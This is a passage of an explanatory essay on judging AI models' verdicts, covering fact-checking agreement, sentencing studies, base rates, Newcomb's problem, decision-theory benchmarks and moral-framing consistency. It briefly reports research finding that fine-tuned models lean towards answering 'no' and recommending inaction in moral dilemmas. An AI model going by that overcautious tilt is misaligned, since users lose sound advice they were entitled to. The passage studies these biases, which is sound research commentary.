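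Grok could not have come near 100 percent on this measure. If the three fact-checkers were unanimous on 39 percent of the posts and split two to one on the other 61 percent, any two of them would agree on about 59 percent of posts on average ($39+61/3$). A judge that always sided with the majority would match an individual fact-checker on about 80 percent of posts on average ($39+61\times2/3$). That maximum would be lower if the fact-checkers sometimes gave three different verdicts on the same post.

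Grok 3 thus agreed with a fact-checker almost as often as another fact-checker did, but that does not mean it is equally accurate. The agreement rates could be similar even if the fact-checkers disagreed on ambiguous posts while Grok made mistakes on clear ones.

Other research has found far more agreement. *Community Notes vs. Snoping* (2023) looked at tweets to which several users had replied with links to professional fact-checks. On average, 97.9 percent of the linked verdicts matched the majority verdict on the same tweet. For Community Notes, in which volunteers write the corrections, the figure was 83.1 percent. Fact-checkers choose which claims to write about and can avoid those they cannot settle, whereas Renault's team had to rate the posts they were given. Some of the replies may also have linked to the same article. And if a tweet has two verdicts and they conflict, one still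 counts as matching the majority, which keeps the average high.

Experts can also disagree about whether claims in AI-written news reports are true. *NewsBench* (2026) measured their agreement at 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy deficit. Experts could reasonably differ over how many governments must say so, and how openly, for the claim to be true.

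### Closer to the average than the judges

When experts disagree and no record can settle the matter, researchers sometimes treat the experts' average as the correct answer. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), in *Justice Quarterly*, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges. All of them sentenced the offenders in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' did and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

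The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the correct sentence, but suggest that models this close to the average can sentence more accurately than judges. However, a model can be closer to the average than judges typically are and still be less accurate. Suppose four judges give sentences of 2, 4, 8 and 10 years. The average is 6 years, and the judges differ from it by 3 years on average. A model that gives 8 years differs from it by only 2. If the right sentence is 8 years, the model is also more accurate than the judges. But if the right sentence is 2 years, the model is wrong by 6 years and the judges by 4 on average.

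If judges as a group punish some kind of offender too harshly, a model that reproduces their average sentence will repeat the injustice in every case. In this example, a program that printed "6 years" without reading the file would match the average exactly. Two cases are too few to show whether the models responded to the details that ought to change a sentence.

Lower variation is valuable in itself because two people who commit the same offence in the same circumstances should receive similar sentences, but similar sentences can all be wrong.

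### When one claim in ten is false

Even a reliable answer key and a high accuracy do not determine how far to trust a particular verdict. Suppose a checker is right about 90 percent of true claims and 90 percent of false ones, and a newspaper runs 1,000 claims through it, of which 100 are false. The checker labels 90 of the false claims "false". It also wrongly labels 90 of the 900 true claims "false". Of its 180 "false" verdicts, half are wrong:

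$$P(\text{claim is false}\mid\text{verdict "false"})=\frac{0.9\times0.1}{0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9}=0.5$$

Its "true" verdicts are much more reliable, with only 10 of 820 wrong. The table shows the same checker's results on different collections of claims.

| Share of claims that are false | "False" verdicts that are wrong | "True" verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | about 1% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% |
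| 90% | about 1% | 50% |

If Grok's verdicts are roughly right overall, the posts that people ask it about may have a mix of true and false claims similar to the middle row's. Fact-checkers' archives contain a far smaller share of true claims. Wack and Warren cite a count in which only 11 percent of PolitiFact's articles and 29 percent of those by Snopes, another American fact-checker, had the verdict "True" or "Mostly true". In the sample that DeVerna and colleagues used, the share was 25 percent.

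A checker that does well on such an archive may therefore be less useful to an editor who runs it on every sentence of a carefully reported article. Most of those sentences are true, so a large share of the sentences it flags will be true. The calculation also assumes that the checker is equally accurate on true and false claims, which tests containing only false claims cannot confirm.

### Replaced models and disputed answer keys

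People no longer use most of the models in these studies. DeVerna's team tested models from early 2025 or before, and Renault's fact-checkers assessed Grok 3. Even the election test, from June 2026, predates GPT-6 Astra. Newer models recall many more facts without search, as the AA-Omniscience results showed, so repeating the PolitiFact test without search would probably give higher scores. The size of the increase can't be inferred from the old scores.

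The answer keys can also be wrong or debatable. In *NewsBench*, senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had called true and an AI judge had called false. They found that in 60 percent of these cases, the AI judge was right to object or the claim was ambiguous. One report, for example, had stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some were still in force. A test that relied on the experts' first answers would have counted many of these objections as AI errors. The reviewers looked only at this kind of disagreement, so the 60 percent figure is not the experts' overall error rate.

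None of these studies tested the current consumer apps on a mix of new true and false claims and compared the verdicts with those of several independent fact-checkers. Such a test would come closest to what happens when someone asks a chatbot about this morning's news. Better models might still fail parts of it. De la Fuente and colleagues think that five of the six chatbots gave the old Arizona deadline because up-to-date information was hard to find online, and a more capable model would probably give the same answer if it found only the old rule.

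## Judging philosophical disputes

An official record can show that a chatbot gave the wrong deadline for fixing a postal ballot, but no record shows whether it is ever right to lie to protect a friend. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) call questions like the one about lying conceptual. Nobody can realistically look up the answer, and there is no widely accepted method for finding it, but people can make progress by considering arguments. Cooper and colleagues think it is easier to judge an argument about such a question than to judge the conclusion. Anyone can check whether some parts of an argument are right.

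### Six tasks in one dispute

In an invented case, a violent man knocks on Ana's door and asks whether her friend is inside. The friend is hiding upstairs, and Ana says the house is empty. Ben thinks she did wrong, because lying is always wrong. Cara thinks she did right, because the lie prevented serious harm. A model that has to decide between them faces at least six tasks.

| Task | Example | Is there a checkable answer? |
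|---|---|---|
| Stating each position fairly | Ben can care about consequences and still think that they never justify a lie | Yes, by comparison with what Ben said |
| Testing validity | All lies are wrong; Ana lied; so Ana did wrong | Yes |
| Finding a word used in two senses | Ana did what she wanted; doing what you want is selfish; so Ana was selfish | Usually |
| Drawing out commitments | Ben must also condemn a lie that keeps a birthday party secret | Yes, once Ben has stated his principle |
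| Judging a thought experiment | Would the lie still be right if the man were a police officer? | Only in part |
| Weighing premises that rest on intuition | Does preventing harm matter more than honesty? | No |

A proof checker can handle the second task once somebody has translated the argument correctly. For the third, a reader can choose one meaning and recheck the premises. If "did what she wanted" means Ana acted on her own wishes, the first premise is true, but acting on a wish to protect somebody isn't selfish. If it means she served her own interests, the second premise is more plausible but the first is false.

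In the fifth task, a model can check whether two cases differ only in the feature under discussion. Replacing the violent man with a police officer changes both the danger to the friend and the authority of the person asking, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. But this check doesn't settle what anyone should think about the officer.

Researchers have begun to test the first task separately. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) extracted the standard arguments, with their premises and conclusions, from encyclopedia articles on three major theories of ethics. They used these to test how well models reconstruct arguments, so a model could do well without endorsing any of the theories. They also examined whether the test measured reasoning or just sensitivity to answer format.

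### Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem, a well-known puzzle about rational choice, shows how much can be checked in a philosophical dispute. A player sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1 million or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A highly accurate predictor has already forecast the choice, and put $1 million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast that the player would take only that box.

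| | The million is there | The opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. As *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) explains, he described two seemingly valid ways of reasoning about it that lead to opposite conclusions.

The case for taking one box starts from the predictor's record. If the predictor is right with probability $p$ whichever choice the player makes, the expected winnings are

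$$\text{one box: } 1{,}000{,}000\,p \qquad\qquad \text{both boxes: } 1{,}000+1{,}000{,}000\,(1-p)$$

If the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, taking one box yields $990,000 on average and taking both yields $11,000. Taking one box has the higher average payoff whenever the predictor's accuracy, $p$, is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

The argument for taking both boxes is that the predictor has already acted, so nothing the player does now can change whether the million is there. If $q$ is the probability that it is there, one box yields $1,000,000q$ on average and both boxes yield $1,000 more, so taking both is better for every value of $q$.

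A model can verify all of this and can also identify that the two calculations conflict because they use different probabilities. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of finding the million given the player's choice, because the choice is evidence about the forecast. Causal decision theory uses a probability that the choice cannot affect, because the choice doesn't cause the forecast. Neither calculation contains a mistake, and arithmetic can't show which probability a rational player should use.

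One-boxers point out that players who take one box usually leave as millionaires. Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewards people who are inclined to take one box, and that every one of those millionaires could have left with another $1,000. They can also use a different puzzle against evidential reasoning. Suppose a gene causes both a tendency to smoke and lung cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. Quitting would be evidence that a person lacks the gene, but it wouldn't change their genes, so this seems a poor reason for someone who enjoys smoking to stop. Defenders of evidential decision theory dispute that it advises quitting.

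A third approach, functional decision theory, is to choose the output of the player's decision procedure that would have the best results. It recommends taking one box, because the forecast depends on that procedure, and it recommends smoking, because the gene does not. Many people find both answers attractive. But someone who adopts the theory for that reason is relying on intuitions about the two cases, and there are no established correct answers to check those intuitions against.

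Professional philosophers are divided on Newcomb's problem. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey collected the views of 1,785 of them. Of those who answered this question, 39 percent accepted or leaned towards taking both boxes, 31 percent accepted or leaned towards taking one, and 30 percent gave another answer, such as being undecided.

### What models answer

According to the research group Epoch AI, the DTBench test has 407 questions with objectively correct answers about situations like Newcomb's problem. Another 130 questions have no correct answer and ask for the model's attitude, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Random guessing would score 40 percent on the first set. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 98 percent. A leading model can therefore be trusted to work out what each theory implies,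 at least for most questions of the kind in this test.

On the attitude questions, models have moved in one direction. Oesterheld and colleagues introduced an earlier version of the test in 2024, and found that more capable models were more likely to take one box. Anthropic found a similar trend when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7 in 2026, according to Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*

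In early 2026, a blogger informally posed Newcomb's problem to seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, and all seven chose one box. The blogger then asked whether they would change their answer if the opaque box could contain only $1,001 instead of $1 million. DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 switched to taking both boxes. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, the post describing the test, suggests that a model that switches was not reasoning from principle.

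The arithmetic points the other way. These are the expected winnings with a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time:

| Possible prize in the opaque box | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| $1,001 | $991 | $1,010 |

With the smaller prize, evidential and functional decision theory recommend taking both boxes unless the predictor is right more than 99.95 percent of the time. Causal decision theory recommends both boxes in either version. DeepSeek therefore applied its principle correctly when it switched to both boxes. Grok 4 calculated nearly the same two amounts but still took one box, which none of the three theories supports. Claude argued that one box still pays a dollar more, which is true if the predictor never errs. The question did not say how accurate the predictor was, and the blogger mostly asked each model only once. Still, the example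 shows that part of a philosophical verdict can be plainly wrong even when the dispute itself is unresolved.

Kundu and colleagues tested whether models act on such principles. Nine models played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The researchers told each model how similar its opponent was to it, from 0 to 100 percent. Causal reasoning always favours defection, but evidential reasoning can favour cooperation if the opponent will probably make the same choice.

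Six models never cooperated at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent similarity, in 70 percent of trials, but stopped cooperating as similarity rose further. Neither theory supports that pattern, since greater similarity only strengthens the evidential case for cooperating. Each level had only ten trials, but a fall from 70 percent to zero is too large to be due to chance.

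### The same choice in different words

Moral verdicts can also fail consistency tests. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave realistic dilemmas to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5. Some of the dilemmas were based on an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

In one comparison, the researchers asked people and models whether someone was wrong to do something, and whether that person would be wrong not to do it. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, the change in wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average. The models' answers shifted by 9.8 to 33.7 points, because they tended to answer "no" to either question.

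The models also tended to recommend inaction. When helping others meant doing something new, such as leaving a meeting for a roommate in trouble, they recommended helping about half the time. When helping meant carrying on as before, such as staying in a job that the person hates but that benefits many people, they recommended it 99.25 percent of the time. People chose to help about half the time in both situations.

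Treating action and inaction differently may reflect a defensible principle, since some philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. But the models' choices also change with whether the answer to a question happens to be "yes" or "no", which is an error on any view because no theory of ethics makes the right choice depend on that.

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about which moral views models hold could not be upheld. A model may still have a stable view on some cases, but one answer to one wording isn't enough to show it.

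Other differences in wording correspond to a real moral question. In one famous pair of cases, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first case, somebody can save them only by diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the second, somebody can save them only by pushing a man off a footbridge into its path. In the PhilPapers survey, 63 percent of philosophers would divert the trolley, but 22 percent would push the man. *A moral Turing test* reports that two GPT-3.5 models, now very old, reproduced the human tendency to accept a sacrifice more readily when it seems less personal. Someone who defends treating the cases differently would say that pushing the man uses him as a tool, whereas the person on the side track is not part of the plan. Critics reply that one person dies instead of five in both cases. Changing the wording can show that a model treats the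 cases differently, but it can't show whether the difference is justified.

### Neutral when answering, decisive when judging

The role a user gives a model can change its verdict as much as the wording does. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) built the No-Consensus benchmark from about 900 questions on which people disagree, including moral dilemmas, political controversies and unsolved scientific questions, such as whether parallel universes exist. Where the researchers knew how people had answered, they generally kept only questions on which at most 70 percent had chosen the same side.

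The researchers tested five models on these questions in several roles. When answering a question, a model could agree, disagree or call the matter debatable. As a judge, it either compared two short texts defending opposite sides, with a tie allowed, or scored each text separately from 0 to 10. In the debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy picked a winner or declared a tie. The researchers counted how often each model stayed neutral, which for a judge meant declaring a tie or giving both texts the same score.

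The table shows the change in a model's neutrality, in percentage points, from its neutrality as an answerer. The ranges cover all five models.

| Type of question | Comparing two texts | Scoring each text separately | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controversial questions | −79 to −96 | −46 to −68 | −35 to −75 |
| Unsolved questions | −78 to −95 | −47 to −72 | −28 to −85 |
| Moral dilemmas | −34 to −69 | −58 to +13 | −3 to −67 |

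Radharapu and colleagues conclude that training a model to give balanced answers may create only a facade of neutrality. But the judges were told to consider how helpful, relevant, accurate and detailed each text was, not to answer the question themselves. One essay on free will can be better than another even if nobody knows whether people have free will, so a judge can give opposing essays different scores without taking a side.

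The researchers have some evidence that the judges took sides. In moral dilemmas, the judges often reasoned in terms of saving the most lives, and in scientific debates with mixed evidence they tended to settle on "no". When the researchers swapped the debating models, each judge declared about as many ties as before, so the number of ties depends mainly on the judge. This doesn't show that the same side won each time.

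All five models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and Mistral 7B) are now old, but the practical lesson will probably stay useful longer than the figures. In an early trial, GPT-4o often picked a side unless the instructions offered a neutral option. Asking "Who is right, Ben or Cara?" encourages the model to pick one of them, so the user should add that "neither" and "the question is open" are acceptable answers.

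But neutrality isn't always correct, because public disagreement doesn't prove that the evidence is evenly balanced. For example, the benchmark includes the question of whether Adam and Eve were historical figures, and Radharapu and colleagues acknowledge that people may disagree about whether it belongs there.

### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Experts may still agree on which arguments are good even when there is no established way to check the conclusions. Cooper and colleagues collected texts that defend a position, paired each with one or more critiques, and rated the critiques from 0 to 1. The two most important ratings are centrality, which measures how much the position depends on the point attacked, and strength, which measures how well the attack succeeds. Raters also gave each critique an overall score.

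One position claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

- "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline" is one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- Therefore, Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, because the premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone can report a moral belief without making a moral claim. A better critique is that the second premise, that all her beliefs are true, implies the moral claim that whenever she believes someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. The experts scored this critique between 0.95 and 1.

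Claude Opus 4 rated the bad critique 0.9. It correctly noted that the premise describes a belief, but still decided that the premise "smuggles in" moral content. Although the prose was fluent, the rating was wrong, and a reader can see why without taking a position on whether morality is objective.

Cooper and colleagues also tested how much experts agree. Four to six people independently rated critiques from a set of 52, then discussed them for seven to eight hours. They could change a rating only for reasons concerning the argument itself, not merely because others disagreed. By the end, only three large disagreements remained. One was over how to interpret a text, another over how compelling an intuitive example was, and the third over whether the original position had already allowed for the objection. The raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though some accepted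 its conclusion and others rejected it.

Across the whole set, individual experts' first ratings differed from the final average by 0.08 to 0.13, on a measure that combines several scores. Ratings by GPT-5, the best model at the time, differed by 0.17. The comparison favours the experts somewhat, because each expert helped produce the final average.

The 2026 version of the collection has 1,461 critiques of 560 positions. It makes up 60 percent of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and DTBench's factual questions and a consistency test make up 20 percent each. The consistency test checks, for example, that a model doesn't give "A and B" a higher probability than "A" alone. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6. The estimated ceiling is about 91, because experts' ratings of critiques vary too much for any model to match them perfectly. Scores had risen steadily since late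 2024, and stronger models have appeared since August.

Gains from reasoning training may not carry over fully to this work. In the 2025 tests, a "thinking" mode slightly improved Claude Opus 4.1's rankings but worsened Claude Sonnet 4's. Cooper and colleagues guess that this is because developers train the mode mainly on mathematics and programming. Writing out some reasoning does seem to help. *ArgBench* (2026), which combines 46 existing tests of how well models handle arguments, found that judging an argument's quality was the hardest skill for models and that step-by-step prompts worked best for it.

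A high score on these ratings still means agreement with a few people. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and the other raters work on similar subjects. The researchers acknowledge that a different group might have disagreed more. Models may also pick up on style, because the researchers' own long critiques were nearly always good and model-written critiques were more often weak.

### What a verdict is worth without an answer key

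Nobody can measure the accuracy of a model's philosophical verdicts, which is the most obvious objection to trusting them. We can check how often it rains when a weather forecaster says 80 percent, but we can't build a similar record for a model that is 80 percent confident in taking one box in Newcomb's problem. The same is true of human philosophers, so the objection can't show that a model's verdict is worth less than a professor's. It is a reason to give little weight to either verdict and to look at the arguments.

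Another objection is that training shapes a model's opinions for reasons unrelated to their truth. An experiment with the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 shows how this can happen. The researchers trained it on two-player games against copies of itself. Each player earned one point if both cooperated and nothing if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned two points and the other player lost one.

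The training program compared 16 attempts at a time and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. Suppose eight attempts cooperate and eight defect. Against a random other attempt in the group, a cooperator scores about −0.07 points on average and a defector about 1.07, so the program reinforces defection. If this continues until every attempt defects, each scores zero, although each would have scored one point if all had cooperated.

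*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that, after training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to say that causal decision theory is the correct theory, even in an abstract discussion. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from the evidential to the causal side and two moved the other way. The paper cautions that the set-up was much simpler than commercial training and that the size of the effect in real products is unknown.

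Teachers and colleagues shape philosophers' opinions too, but philosophers have had many different teachers, whereas every copy of a model has had the same training. Models from different companies also seem to have more similar views than philosophers do. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* describes how the philosopher David Freeborn gave the PhilPapers survey questions to a range of models, which often agreed where philosophers differ. For example, the models favoured vegetarianism or veganism, while 48 percent of the philosophers surveyed accepted or leaned towards eating animal products. Freeborn warns against calling these answers beliefs, because a model may be playing a role and may change its answer under pressure.

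Models also understate disagreement when they describe other people's views. In *The Collapse of Heterogeneity in Silicon Philosophers*, Shi and Haupt (2026) gave seven models the professional profiles of 277 real philosophers and asked them to answer as each philosopher would. The real philosophers' answers varied 1.4 to 2.4 times as much as the models' imitations. The models also gave specialists in the same field similar views where the survey data showed no link between specialty and view. A user who asks a model what philosophers think may therefore get an answer that overstates their agreement.

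Agreement among models could still be a sign that they are right. Better reasoners may increasingly take one box because good reasoning leads there, but the trend would look the same if newer models had learned more from websites whose users favour one-boxing, or if human raters had preferred answers that sound cooperative. The experiment with Kimi makes these last two explanations more credible, because it changed a model's opinion without giving it any new argument. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to train models of similar ability on texts with different mixtures of opinion. If the models still converged on one-boxing, that would be better evidence for it.

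Persuasive prose is also a problem. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of AI in research, reports that GPT-3 could already produce text comparable to that of professional philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, and that non-experts found it especially hard to tell the difference. In Radharapu and colleagues' experiment, texts that models wrote for opposite sides of a question often earned similarly high scores. A reader impressed by an essay defending Cara's view should therefore also ask for one defending Ben's.

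Models are trained on far more philosophy than any person has read. This should help most with finding existing arguments and stating them fairly. It helps less with weighing them, because finding an intuition in a thousand papers doesn't show that it is correct. Training mostly on English-language philosophy also exposes a model to some objections far more often than others.

A model can also keep producing objections long after a human colleague would have lost patience, but their quality is uneven. Cooper and colleagues found that models sometimes made a correct point and then explained it in a way that showed they had misunderstood it. A user who asks for 20 objections to Ben's rule might get two that are worth an afternoon's thought, but would still have to use their own judgement to work out which two.

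Finally, defenders of models point out that human experts are unreliable too. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order in which professional philosophers read moral cases affects their judgements, though it is irrelevant. This undermines the idea that a philosopher's intuition is a neutral standard that models fail to meet. But it doesn't show that models are sound, and they have similar flaws. In the test of yes-or-no questions about behaviour, the models' inconsistency was at least twice the human average. Those people were not philosophers, and the models date from 2024 or earlier, so it is still unclear how today's models compare with professional philosophers.

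### Deferring to experts or following the reasons

A patient who can't assess a diagnosis can reasonably defer to a doctor, because medicine has ways of finding out which doctors are usually right. Philosophy has far fewer ways of finding out which philosophers are. A majority among trained philosophers is some evidence for a view if they tend to converge on the truth, but it isn't clear that they do, and on some questions, such as Newcomb's problem, no view has a majority.

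It is also hard to decide whose expertise counts. *2020 PhilPapers Survey results* calls decision theorists "astonishingly wrong" about Newcomb's problem and checks whether other specialists in the survey did better. Among 100 philosophers of language, 47 percent took both boxes and 25 percent took one, and the split was similar among 96 philosophers of mind. Someone who chooses experts by whether they give the right answer must already have decided what that answer is. The same is true of a user who trusts a chatbot because it agrees with them on free will.

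Some people think deference is especially inappropriate in ethics. If Ana tells the truth or lies only because a chatbot told her to, she may do the right thing without understanding why it is right, and she will need to ask again when the next case is slightly different. But someone who must act tonight may have no time to study the question, and someone who knows that anger distorts their judgement may do better to follow a calm adviser. The adviser's reasons would help both people, but the angry person has grounds for deferring even if they can't yet appreciate those reasons.

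People can use a model without deferring to its conclusion by following the rule that Cooper and colleagues gave their raters. Under this rule, they change their minds when the model shows them something about the argument that they had missed, but not just because it disagrees. One drawback is that the rule ignores disagreement by itself, which is still some evidence of a mistake. The rule also doesn't help when the two sides understand each other but have different basic intuitions. A model can report that many people share Cara's intuition, but its own agreement adds little evidence because it learned about the intuition from what people wrote.

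Sometimes a user doesn't need to choose between the theories. With only $1,001 at stake and a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time, evidential, causal and functional decision theory all recommend taking both boxes. A model that points this out gives a useful verdict that the user can check line by line.

With $1 million at stake, the theories lead to different choices, and a user who is unsure between them might compare the possible losses under each. Taking both boxes costs $979,000 on average by the evidential calculation, while taking one box costs $1,000 by the causal calculation. If the user weights these losses by how likely each theory is to be correct, taking one box is better as long as evidential decision theory has more than about a 0.1 percent chance of being right. The model can do this calculation reliably too. But a committed two-boxer can reject the method, because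 the choice can then depend on a theory they consider mistaken, simply because the loss under that theory is larger.
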